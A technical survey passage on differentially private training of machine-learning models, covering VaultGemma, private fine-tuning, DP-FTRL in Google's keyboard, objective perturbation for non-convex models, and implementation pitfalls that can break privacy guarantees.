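Training with differential privacy made the model considerably less capable. The table compares its benchmark scores, in percent, with those of a newer non-private Gemma model and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

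| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote in their announcement of *VaultGemma* that it was about five years behind non-private models. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 may come from using the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe rather than from private training.

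The guarantee protects individual sequences, and a person or a document can appear in several. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times and counted every copy as a separate record. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records guarantees only ε = 14, with δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The actual protection may be better, but the headline figure of 2.0 does not apply to such a document.

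Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, although every non-private Gemma model they tested showed some. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

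The two results are compatible. DP-SGD limits what the model learns from any one sequence, but a passage that occurs in many sequences can still strongly influence the model. Diwan and colleagues could not check whether VaultGemma's training data contained these passages, though text repeated that often in one web collection is likely to occur in another.

### Private fine-tuning in 2026

Fine-tuning a large language model with DP-SGD still takes less compute than training one from scratch, and recent work has extended it to new kinds of data. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) adapted a four-billion-parameter code-completion model to internal code at the software company JetBrains. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, with DP-SGD from Opacus and the AdamW optimiser.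 The table compares the model before fine-tuning with the versions fine-tuned with and without privacy. ChrF++ measures overlap with the code the programmer wrote, and the judge is another language model that rates each completion from 0 to 1.

| | ChrF++ | Judge's rating | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | – |
| Non-private fine-tuning | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.901 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε ≈ 30 | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.606 |

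The private model kept most of the improvement, and the membership inference attack did much worse against it. However, the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the non-private one on 8 million, so the noise is not the only difference between them. The formal guarantee is also very weak, since e³⁰ is about ten trillion. The evidence for privacy is that one attack mostly failed, and a better attack could succeed. JetBrains used the model only for research and did not deploy it.

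Accuracy falls further at stricter privacy budgets, and much current research tries to reduce this loss by training fewer parameters. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) train only some of the model's layers. Choosing the layers using the private data would use up privacy budget, so they first generate synthetic text privately and use that instead. They test each candidate set of layers under the most damaging noise of the size DP-SGD will add. At ε = 5, this method raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a small language model, from 65.0% to 67.3% on four standard language tasks.

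Average accuracy can hide a privately trained model's failure to learn new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were newer than its original training data. They asked the model to write articles on those 355 topics and used another model to check each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after non-private fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% for the original model. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore did not measurably improve the model's factual accuracy on these topics, although its training loss fell steadily.

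Human raters agreed with the direction of these results, though they sometimes disagreed with the automatic checker on individual claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise flattens the model's predictions, which gives wrong words a larger share of the probability. A fact had to recur several times in the training data before a private model learned it. Private fine-tuning left facts from the original, non-private training largely intact. Private pre-training did more harm, and VaultGemma wrote less accurate articles than the non-private Gemma models.

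### Correlated noise and Google's keyboard

Some private models trained on noisy gradients use DP-FTRL, which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead of DP-SGD. Both methods clip gradients, but they add noise differently. DP-SGD draws independent noise at every step, and the noise accumulates in the parameters. After t steps of equal size, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is √t times that of a single step. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across steps so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise.

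The original version adds up the gradients in a binary tree. Suppose training has 1,024 steps, each record is used in only one of them, and noise of standard deviation σ is enough to hide a record in a single step's gradient sum. Each step's gradient sum is included in 11 nodes of the tree, one at each level, so each node needs noise of standard deviation √11·σ. Any running total of the gradients is the sum of at most 10 nodes, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most √110·σ, or about 10.5σ. If independent noise were added at each step instead, the running total's noise would reach 32σ by the last step.

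Newer versions, called MF-DP-FTRL, find the best correlations by factorising a matrix, and DP-SGD is the special case with no correlation. The privacy proof relies on clipping and Gaussian noise, so, like DP-SGD's, it doesn't require convexity. MF-DP-FTRL also works without random sampling, which DP-SGD depends on for much of its privacy.

Google trains the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. It began with federated learning, in which phones compute the gradients and the raw text stays on the device. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) dates this approach to 2017, and *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Google Research, 2024) dates the first formal privacy guarantees to 2022. A phone takes part only when it is charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server cannot draw the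 random batches that DP-SGD's analysis assumes. DP-FTRL is suitable for phones because its analysis does not require random batches.

In October 2026, Google Research announced a replacement, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Only approved programs can decrypt the data, and they run on servers inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so outsiders can check how they add noise. Current hardware of this kind has known security weaknesses, as the paper acknowledges.

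The new system still uses MF-DP-FTRL, but it controls when each phone's data enters training. Over 5,000 rounds for an English model, the old system could use one phone up to 8 times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new one used each phone at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same privacy budget, the required noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

Daly and colleagues then tested a new English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. People typed as fast as with the previous model and corrected its suggestions about as often. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Its privacy loss in zCDP, which equals μ²/2 for a Gaussian mechanism, was 0.215, down from 0.641. At δ = 10⁻⁸, these values correspond to ε of about 3.6 and 6.6 for each device. Daly and colleagues describe the new budget as three times smaller, but ε fell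 by a little less than half.

So far, the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Random sampling doesn't strengthen its privacy guarantee, because the operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding that choice of uploads in future, which would allow a smaller ε with the same noise.

### The memory needed for clipping

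Clipping requires only the length of each record's gradient, but the simplest method stores the whole gradient. VaultGemma's developers used this method despite the extra memory it needs. Each chip processed four sequences at a time and did this 64 times before every update.

Two shortcuts avoid storing each record's complete gradient. For a linear layer, that gradient is the product of two matrices, one with the layer's inputs at each token and the other with the gradients at its outputs. Fast gradient clipping forms this product one layer at a time, keeps only its length, and then runs a second backward pass with each record's loss weighted so that its gradient is clipped. Ghost clipping computes the length without forming the product, using the inner products between all pairs of tokens. This takes little memory for short texts, but the memory needed grows with the square of the text's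 length.

Ullah and colleagues estimate the length instead. They multiply one of the two matrices by a random matrix with about 32 columns, which makes the product much smaller but leaves its squared length correct on average. The table shows how many extra numbers each method needs per record for a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, calculated from their formulas.

| | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
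|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | 17 million | 17 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2 million | 134 million |
| Randomised clipping | 33,000 | 262,000 |

For one layer, the error in the estimated squared length has a standard deviation of up to 25% when the random matrix has 32 columns. If the estimate is too low, the record's gradient is still longer than C after clipping, and the usual privacy proof fails. Ullah and colleagues therefore treat the sensitivity as random and average the privacy loss over its possible values. This requires little extra noise in practical settings.

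Randomised clipping matched the accuracy of ordinary DP-SGD in fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on long texts. It used up to 40% less memory and half as much computation for the largest linear layer, but it does not reduce the accuracy lost to noise.

### How little noise is too little?

VaultGemma and the JetBrains model both used noise multipliers below 1. For one pass over the data in M batches, Ertan and van Dijk give a noise multiplier threshold of 1/√(2 ln M). Below that threshold, a worst-case attacker does much better than guessing.

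A simple attack shows where this number comes from. Suppose an attacker sees every noisy sum and knows everything except whether one record took part. After subtracting the other records' gradients and dividing by C, the attacker has M noise values, one of which is shifted by 1 if the record took part. The largest of M noise values is typically about z√(2 ln M). If that is less than 1, the shifted value tends to stand out above the others.

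The JetBrains run made one pass of about 156 steps, and its noise multiplier of 0.27 was below the threshold of 0.31 for that many steps. If its batches were shuffled, the theorem implies that a worst-case attacker could keep both the false positive rate and the false negative rate at or below 28%. VaultGemma took about 24,500 steps per pass, which gives a threshold of 0.22, and its multiplier was well above that at 0.61. It used a form of Poisson sampling, to which the result extends only up to a constant factor.

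Ertan and van Dijk present the threshold as a limit on how accurate private models can be, and in their experiments noise at that level reduced accuracy substantially. But how much a given z reduces accuracy depends on the batch size, as VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences show. Crossing the threshold also doesn't by itself imply weak privacy. With 100 million records and δ = 1/n, the theorem implies only that ε is at least about 1 for a single pass, which Ponomareva and colleagues would still count as strong privacy. Standard accountants give ε values far above 10 for the same noise over a realistic number of passes.

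The theorem also assumes an attacker who sees every update. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this assumption, not to DP-SGD itself.

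## Can objective perturbation be extended to non-convex models?

So far, objective perturbation has worked without convexity only on small problems. Neel and colleagues dropped the convexity assumption, but their methods need a solver that reliably finds the global minimum, and the noise grows quickly with the number of parameters. Other researchers have kept the loss convex and relaxed the gradient bound or the smoothness condition. Others have replaced a neural network with a convex model that resembles it.

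### Choosing from a finite set of parameters

The first algorithm of Neel and colleagues restricts θ to a finite set of candidates, such as all vectors with whole-number coordinates and length at most R. Any two candidates must be at least τ apart. The loss can have any shape, provided one record's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between candidates.

Ordinary objective perturbation fails here for the same reason as in the two-well example. Suppose the candidates are 0, 1 and 2, and all three have the same loss on the dataset. The random linear term changes the loss at 1 by the average of its changes at 0 and 2, so 1 never has the lowest perturbed loss on its own. Adding a record with a lower loss at 1 than at 0 or 2 makes 1 a possible unique minimizer, and that output would reveal that the record was added.

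The remedy is to lift the candidates onto a sphere in one more dimension:

π(θ) = (θ, √(R² − ‖θ‖²)) / R.

Every lifted candidate has length 1. With R = 2, the candidates 0, 1 and 2 move to (0, 1), (0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0), which lie on a quarter circle. The algorithm draws a normal vector η with d + 1 coordinates and releases the candidate that minimises the total loss minus ηᵀπ(θ). If η is long enough and points towards (0.5, 0.87), the algorithm now releases candidate 1, because the inner product of two unit vectors is largest when they coincide. For the same reason, every other candidate is the best choice for some η.

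The privacy proof uses replace-one neighbours. Suppose θ̂ wins on D with noise η. The proof shows that θ̂ also wins on D′ if we add c·π(θ̂) to the noise, for a suitable number c. Let v be any rival candidate:

1. Replacing one record can improve v's score relative to θ̂'s by at most 2L‖θ̂ − v‖.
2. The extra noise improves θ̂'s score relative to v's by c·π(θ̂)ᵀ(π(θ̂) − π(v)). Because both lifted vectors have length 1, this equals (c/2)‖π(θ̂) − π(v)‖².
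3. Lifting and dividing by R shrinks distances by a factor of at most R, so the improvement is at least c‖θ̂ − v‖²/(2R²).
4. Since ‖θ̂ − v‖ is at least τ, the choice c = 4LR²/τ is enough to keep θ̂ ahead.

The second step depends on θ̂ and v having equal lengths. Without the lift, the improvement would be c·θ̂ᵀ(θ̂ − v), which is negative for θ̂ = 1 and v = 2. Extra noise in the direction of θ̂ would then favor v, which is longer, over θ̂.

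It remains to compare the densities of η and η + c·π(θ̂). Neel and colleagues treat the component of η along π(θ̂) as a single normal variable, which leads to

σ = 7LR²·√(ln(1/δ)) / (τε).

This step has a gap because the direction π(θ̂) is not fixed in advance. The algorithm favours candidates that point the same way as η. Redberg and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in the 2012 proof by Kifer and colleagues. We can repair the argument by using the whole length of η as the bound, but the guarantee gets weaker as the number of parameters grows. With δ = 4 × 10⁻⁹ and noise calibrated for ε = 1, the repaired bound is about 1.2 for 23 parameters and about 13.5 for 10,000.

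### A test on census data

Neel and colleagues tested the algorithm on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 15,682 records, half from each income group, and seven attributes encoded as 23 features. The model was a linear classifier with whole-number weights and R = √23, which allows more than 94 billion candidates.

They minimised the number of misclassified records instead of the logistic loss. This loss is not convex, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so DP-SGD cannot minimise it directly. They wrote the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi found the minimum every time and was often faster than the logistic regression baseline, but some runs took very long.

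Over 15 runs, the classifiers were on average substantially more accurate than logistic regression trained with DP-SGD, and their accuracy varied less. The setup favoured DP-SGD, because Neel and colleagues chose the features that suited logistic regression best and tuned DP-SGD separately for each ε without counting the tuning against the privacy budget.

Theory does not explain this success. At ε = 1, the formula gives a σ of about 708 misclassified records, and η has a typical length of about 3,500. The noise can therefore change a classifier's score by the equivalent of 22% of the dataset. At 95% confidence, the accuracy theorem's bound on excess error is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

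The integer program also departs from the privacy proof, because it represents √(R² − ‖θ‖²) by an extra variable that can be smaller than the root. When the last coordinate of η is negative, as it is in half of all draws, the solver lowers that variable and minimises a different objective from the one in the proof. The experiment is good evidence that an exact solver can handle a small non-convex problem, but weaker evidence for the stated level of privacy.

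### Averaging many solutions

The second algorithm allows continuous parameters in a bounded region. Neel and colleagues combine objective perturbation with output perturbation:

1. Draw a noise vector with independent, exponentially distributed coordinates.
2. Find parameters that minimise the total loss minus the inner product of this vector with θ, to within a known error.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh noise and average the solutions.
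4. Add Laplace noise to the average and release the result. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially on both sides of zero.

The privacy proof needs a bound on how far the average can move when one record changes. A single solution can jump from one well of the loss to another, but the average is much more stable. Suppose the left-hand well is slightly deeper. The noise moves the minimum to the right-hand well only if it exceeds some threshold. Replacing a record shifts that threshold slightly, so the solution changes wells only for the few noise draws that fall between the old and new thresholds.

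Suggala and Netrapalli had proved a general bound of this kind for learning from a stream of data, without assuming convexity. Neel and colleagues use it to set the Laplace noise. The proof assumes that the losses are bounded and cannot change too quickly as the parameters change, but it doesn't require smoothness.

However, averaging can ruin accuracy. If half the solutions lie near −1 and half near +1, their average is near 0, where the loss may peak between two minima. Convexity rules this out, so the accuracy theorem assumes a convex loss. Without convexity, a user can still run the algorithm privately but has to test whether the released model is accurate.

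Averaging also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a model has 23 parameters and we want the average to be within 1% of its expected value, where each coordinate's error is measured relative to that parameter's range and the errors are added up. A standard bound requires about 40 million solutions to guarantee this with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

### Why neither algorithm scales to neural networks

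Both privacy proofs assume that the solver finds the global minimum or a solution whose value is within a known distance of it. Integer-program solvers can certify this because they also compute a lower limit on the best possible value and stop when their solution reaches it. An earlier method by Neel, Roth and Wu uses such certificates to preserve privacy even if the solver sometimes fails. Gradient descent on a neural network gives no certificate, and exact solvers are far too slow for large networks. On the Adult dataset, Neel and colleagues had difficulty with more than 30 features.

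The other obstacle is the amount of noise. With the settings of the Adult experiment, R² equals the number of parameters d, so σ grows in proportion to d and the length of η in proportion to d^(3/2). At ε = 1 and the same δ, that length is equivalent to about 970,000 misclassified records for a model with 1,000 parameters and 31 billion for one with a million. These figures use the published σ, and repairing the proof would require more noise.

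The averaging algorithm does not avoid the problem. Even for convex losses, its bound on the excess loss per record scales as d^(5/4)/√(nε). With d = 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, keeping this below 0.1 would require n to be about three billion records, ignoring constants.

### Relaxing the gradient bound

Requiring a gradient bound L excludes linear regression with squared loss, because its gradient keeps growing as θ fits the data worse. Restricting θ to a bounded region bounds the gradient, but a larger region requires more noise.

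Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, avoid this by adding random curvature as well as a random tilt. They choose a public reference point θ_c and minimise

F(θ) + aᵀ(θ − θ_c) + (s²/2)(θ − θ_c)ᵀW(θ − θ_c).

Here a is a normally distributed vector, s sets the strength of the added curvature, and W = GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normals. The bound applies only to how much two records' gradients can differ at θ_c, rather than to the gradients everywhere.

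With one parameter and θ_c = 0, the proof is roughly as follows. The random tilt hides the sum of the gradients at 0, as the Gaussian mechanism would. The proof can then subtract each record's gradient at 0, leaving only the gradient's change between 0 and θ. By smoothness, replacing a record changes the remaining slope at θ by at most 2β|θ|. A change of at most 2β in the added curvature offsets this exactly, however large θ is, so the random curvature hides the record without a global gradient bound.

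The difference can be large. For linear regression with 25 features between −1 and 1 and labels in the same range, the paper's formulas give a gradient bound of 255 for a region of diameter 10 and 2,505 for a region of diameter 100. At θ = 0, two records' gradients differ by at most 10 for either region. In Cortild and Cartis's experiments on problems of this type, the loss with linear perturbation rose as the region grew, while the loss with quadratic perturbation stayed about the same.

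Under the weaker assumption, the theorem requires added curvature of at least 16β/ε in every direction with high probability for a loss that curves in only one direction. This is eight times the minimum λ of Kifer and colleagues. The added curvature biases the solution towards the reference point θ_c, which reduces accuracy if θ_c is a poor guess.

The method still requires a convex and smooth loss. A non-convex objective can have negative curvature as large as nβ, which grows with the number of records n. The curvature that the theorem requires doesn't grow with n, so in general it cannot cancel this negative curvature.

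### Relaxing the smoothness condition

Chen and Chua consider convex losses whose corners come from absolute values. The absolute value may be implicit, as in max(0, x) = (|x| + x)/2. Their method also covers losses that contain an ℓ1 norm, which is a sum of absolute values.

They replace |x| with its average over small random shifts, E|x + μk|, where k is a standard normal variable and μ sets the width of the smoothing. Far from the corner, shifts to the left and right cancel because the function is straight on both sides. The error at x is at most

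√(2/π)·μ·exp(−x²/(2μ²)).

With μ = 0.1, the error is about 0.08 at the corner but less than one millionth at x = 0.5. The curvature of the smoothed function is at most 1/μ, or 10, so standard objective perturbation applies to it.

Earlier analyses applied the largest error, the one at the corner, to every record. Chen and Chua instead use the error at each record's own position. If few records lie near a corner at the best parameters, the total error is negligible, and the method reaches the best possible rate for private convex learning. The result holds only for some values of ε and δ, and the condition on the records is hard to check because the best parameters are unknown.

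In simulations with 5 to 30 parameters and up to 2,000 records, the method outperformed noisy stochastic gradient descent at small ε and performed comparably at larger ε. Chen and Chua mention networks with rectified linear units among the problems that corners make difficult, but smoothing the corners of such a network does not make it convex.

### Replacing the network with a convex model

Another approach is to change the model until its training problem is convex. A two-layer network with rectified linear units computes

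Σⱼ αⱼ·max(0, uⱼᵀx).

The weights uⱼ determine when a unit is active and what it outputs, and αⱼ multiplies that output, so the training problem is not convex. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen proved that the training problem for a sufficiently wide network of this kind has an exact convex equivalent. The convex problem needs separate weights for every pattern of active and inactive records that a unit can produce. Their upper bound on the number of patterns is about 4 × 10¹⁵ for just 100 records with 10 features.

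Romijnders and Koskela (2024), in *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy*, use a random sample of these patterns. They draw vectors u₁, …, u_P at random, fix them, and predict with

Σᵢ 1[uᵢᵀx ≥ 0]·vᵢᵀx,

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each uᵢ acts as a fixed gate that lets the features through or blocks them. Training changes only the weights vᵢ, and the prediction is linear in those weights, so a convex loss gives a convex training problem.

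They trained the model with noisy gradient descent instead of objective perturbation, using fixed batches and clipping each record's gradient. They calculated the final model's privacy with a last-iterate analysis. The table compares test accuracies, with privacy measured for replace-one neighbours.

| | MNIST, ε = 4.76 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, DP-SGD | 94.3% | 42.5% |
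| Convex model, DP-SGD | 94.9% | 41.5% |
| Convex model, noisy gradient descent on fixed batches | 94.4% | 41.0% |

The convex model nearly matched the network, but the network was weak because it worked on raw pixels without convolutional layers, which are much better suited to images. The privacy guarantee in the last row also requires a sufficiently small step size, which Romijnders and Koskela assumed but did not enforce in their main runs.

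With two classes and the logistic loss, the convex model is a generalised linear model, so objective perturbation could train it. But the gates would make this harder because they lengthen the feature vector. If x has length 1 and half of the P gates are open, the combined feature vector has length √(P/2). The gradient bound grows in proportion to this length, and the smoothness constant grows in proportion to its square, P/2.

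### Graph networks with a convex final layer

Graph convolutional networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) redesigned such a network in *GCON* so that objective perturbation could train it. They protect the edges between nodes, so neighbouring datasets differ in one edge, and they treat the nodes, features and training labels as public.

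GCON has three stages:

1. An ordinary neural network compresses each node's features. It uses only public data, so training it requires no noise.
2. Each node repeatedly averages its features with those of its neighbours, mixing back a fraction α of its original features at every step.
3. A single linear layer predicts the labels from the averaged features. Its loss is convex, and objective perturbation trains it with gamma noise.

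One edge can affect the features of many nodes, so the standard proof for one changed record does not apply directly. Wei and colleagues bound the total change in all feature vectors after m averaging steps by

(2(1 − α)/α)·(1 − (1 − α)^m).

With α = 0.8, this is 0.48 after two steps and 0.50 after ten. With α = 0.2, it rises from 2.88 to 7.14. DP-SGD is at a disadvantage here because its usual analysis assumes that every affected gradient changes completely. In a two-layer network where a node can have 50 neighbours, this assumption gives a sensitivity of at least 100C.

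Wei and colleagues tested GCON on four graphs with ε between 0.5 and 4, averaging results over ten runs. GCON was more accurate than DP-SGD and the other private methods in every setting. Its advantage was smaller on the graph where connected nodes often have different labels, since averaging over neighbours helps less there. Wei and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of edges, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee than the usual choice.

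The result depends on what counts as private. If the features or labels were sensitive too, the first stage, which contains the non-convex network, would need its own private training method, such as DP-SGD.

### How far the extensions go

None of these methods trains an ordinary multilayer neural network on private data with objective perturbation. Neel and colleagues come closest in theory, but they tested only a linear classifier with 23 features. Their discrete algorithm also needs a corrected privacy proof. GCON is the more practical example to follow because it confines the non-convex part of the network to public data and uses objective perturbation only for a convex final layer.

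## What must an implementation get right for each guarantee to hold?

Both privacy proofs describe an ideal algorithm. A program that departs from it can still train an accurate model, so the trainer can't tell from accuracy whether the stated privacy guarantee holds. With objective perturbation, the usual mistakes are stopping the solver too early and assuming a wrong bound on the features. With DP-SGD, they are sampling batches differently from the method assumed in the privacy accounting and dividing the gradient sum by a number that depends on the data. Both methods also rely on noise that a computer can only approximate.

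### Stopping before the exact minimum

The classical proof holds only at the exact minimiser θ̂, but real solvers stop a small distance away. Iyengar, Near and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, proposed AMP, which hides that distance with a little extra noise:

1. Reserve a small part of the privacy budget, ε₂ and δ₂, for the extra noise.
2. Draw b and form the perturbed objective as usual.
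3. Run any solver until the gradient of the perturbed objective has norm at most τ, a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ_out to each parameter and release the result.

Let θ̃ be the point where the solver stops. Strong convexity guarantees that it lies within τ/λ of θ̂.

The proof then treats the output as the sum of two releases. One is the exact minimiser θ̂, which ordinary objective perturbation protects. The other is the solver's error θ̃ − θ̂ plus the output noise, which is a Gaussian mechanism. The two privacy losses add up by composition, and summing the releases is post-processing.

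The sensitivity of the solver's error is 2τ/λ, because the errors on two neighbouring datasets can point in opposite directions. Redberg and colleagues use this value. Iyengar and colleagues use only half of it, τ/λ, in their noise formula, so anyone who follows that formula should double σ_out. Their proof for general convex losses also contains the flaw found in 2023, so the figures here apply only to generalised linear models.

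Iyengar and colleagues suggest allocating 1% of ε and δ to the output noise. The table shows the result for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, calculated from their formula with the doubled sensitivity.

| λ | Threshold τ | Greatest distance from the minimum | Output noise σ_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.027 |

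In the earlier example with 10,000 records, 100 features and λ = 5, the random tilt gave each parameter noise of about 0.14. Adding output noise of 2.7 would overwhelm the model, but adding 0.027 would raise the total noise by only 2%. The smaller threshold is realistic, since Iyengar and colleagues reached 1/n² on the averaged loss for every dataset they tried. This is equivalent to τ = 1/n on the summed loss, or 0.0001 with 10,000 records.

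Redberg and colleagues also tighten the accounting by adding the Rényi divergences of the two releases instead of splitting ε between them. Their experiments used τ = 0.01 and σ_out = 0.15. At λ = 5, the output noise then has μ = 0.004/0.15 = 0.027, compared with about 0.24 for the objective's own noise, so it adds less than 1% to the combined μ. But noise of 0.15 is as large as the noise from the tilt. Reducing τ to 0.0001 would only require more computing time, and σ_out = 0.0015 would then give the same privacy loss and hardly affect the model.

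The program must release the model only if the gradient check passes. Running a fixed number of steps cannot replace the check, as Redberg and colleagues explain, because the minimiser can be anywhere and the trainer does not know how far away the solver started. If the solver reaches its iteration limit before the check passes, the program must continue or release nothing. The check must also use the Euclidean norm. By default, SciPy's BFGS solvers test the largest coordinate of the gradient in absolute value, and with 100 parameters the Euclidean norm can be ten times as large.

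AMP places no other requirements on the solver. The trainer may start it anywhere, even at the non-private solution, and may try several step sizes without further privacy loss, provided b stays the same. Drawing a new b and keeping the better model would use the data a second time and add to the privacy loss.

### Clipping the loss in advance

Redberg and colleagues extend AMP to losses without a gradient bound L, such as squared loss, by clipping gradients as DP-SGD does. They run AMP on a modified loss whose gradients are the clipped gradients of the original loss.

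For a generalised linear model, this loss is convex. One example is the squared loss r²/2, where r is the prediction error. If the feature vector has length 1 and C = 1, the clipped loss is r²/2 when r is between −1 and 1, and |r| − 1/2 outside that range. An error of 3 then contributes 2.5 instead of 4.5, and its gradient has length 1 instead of 3. The curvature of the clipped loss is still at most β, because the straight parts have no curvature.

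An implementation of objective perturbation must perturb the loss values as well as the gradients. Many solvers choose their step length by comparing loss values, and they can stall if the values and gradients come from different functions.

The classical proof assumes a second derivative everywhere, but the curvature jumps where the curved and straight parts meet. Chaudhuri and colleagues had already handled such jumps for a smoothed hinge loss. Redberg and colleagues say the same argument works here but leave the details to the reader.

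### A fixed number of gradient steps

Watkins and Arora don't add noise a second time. Their algorithm draws b once, runs plain gradient descent on the whole dataset for N steps from a fixed starting point, and releases the last iterate θ_N.

The proof uses the map from the noise vector b to θ_N. After enough steps, this map is one-to-one on a large ball of noise vectors and doesn't shrink the volume of any region too much, so the change of variables works much as it does for the exact minimiser. The noise now equals −∇F(θ_N) only approximately, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. δ includes the probability that b falls outside the ball.

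The theorem covers generalised linear models with a quadratic regulariser, provided the curvature of the loss does not change too abruptly. Logistic loss meets this condition. The paper's main example is logistic regression on a million records, each with a 10,000-feature vector of length at most 1. It uses λ = 10,000, σ = 10 and replace-one neighbours. The simplest version of the theorem requires 1,319 steps and gives δ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1. A more precise version requires 519 steps for δ = 9.9 × 10⁻⁸.

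The number of steps depends heavily on λ. With λ reduced to 100 in this example, the simple formula gives about 195,000 steps, each a pass over all million records. AMP could use a faster solver on the same problem, so avoiding the output noise can require much more computation.

The starting point must not depend on b. Watkins and Arora show that, for some losses, such a start can cancel the noise completely. Suppose the regularised objective is θ²/2 + sθ, where s is a sum over the private records. With the noise term, its slope at θ is θ + s + b. If gradient descent starts at θ = b with step size 0.5, the first step gives

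b − 0.5(b + s + b) = −s/2.

The output contains no noise and reveals s exactly. AMP would accept this point only if its gradient were tiny, and would then add noise to it.

### Bounds that every record obeys

The values L = 1 and β = 1/4 for logistic regression assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. A record with a longer vector gets weaker protection than the stated ε. The simplest fix is to shorten only the longer vectors to length 1, as Iyengar and colleagues do, or to rescale every vector to length 1, as Redberg and colleagues do. Both methods treat each record separately, so neither weakens the privacy guarantee.

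Dividing all records by the length of the longest vector in the dataset weakens privacy, because one person's data then affects everyone's features. Standardising each feature with the dataset's mean and standard deviation causes the same problem. This also applies to DP-SGD, which cannot use batch normalisation for the same reason. Using feature ranges that are public or estimated with differential privacy avoids the problem.

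The bounds must account for the intercept, which is easy to forget. A model that adds a constant to its predictions in effect has an extra feature equal to 1, so a feature vector of length 1 becomes one of length √2. The correct bounds for logistic regression are then L = √2 and β = 1/2, and Redberg and colleagues set C = √2 for the same reason. If a program keeps the bounds for length 1 and uses σ = 4.1 with λ = 5, it reports ε = 1, but the formula with the correct bounds gives about 1.5.

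### Noise on a real computer

The proofs assume that noise can take any real value. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and its random number generator can produce only some of those.

Suppose a noise generator produces only multiples of 0.01. One coordinate of a gradient sum is 0.500 without a certain record and 0.505 with it. If the noisy value is 1.230, the noise was either 0.730 or 0.725. The generator cannot produce 0.725, so the record must be absent. Double-precision numbers are much closer together, but an attacker who knows how the generator works can run the same kind of check on their last digits.

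Mironov described this attack for Laplace noise in 2012. Ten years later, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues extended it to Gaussian noise, including the noise in DP-SGD. One defence is to round the data to a fixed grid and draw the noise from the same grid. Jin and colleagues warned that some grid-based generators take longer to produce large values, so an attacker who can time them learns something about the noise. Opacus has a secure mode that combines several Gaussian draws into one, which makes the check much harder.

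The same idea applies to objective perturbation because −∇F(θ̂) reproduces the noise vector, although the solver's error makes the last digits inexact. Rounding also limits the practical significance of Watkins and Arora's theorem. In their example, the theoretical error shrinks by a factor of more than 10²⁵ after 1,500 steps, but double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

A much simpler mistake is to publish the random seed. Anyone with the training script and the seed can regenerate b, so destroying b doesn't keep it secret. In DP-SGD, a known seed reveals the noise and which examples were in each batch. Production runs therefore need a cryptographically secure generator and a seed that nobody keeps.

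### Poisson batches and shuffled batches

DP-SGD's accountants usually assume Poisson sampling, but many programs shuffle the records and cut them into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD, wrote that they formed batches by random permutation for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024), state-of-the-art implementations still often used shuffling, even though the reported guarantees assumed Poisson sampling.

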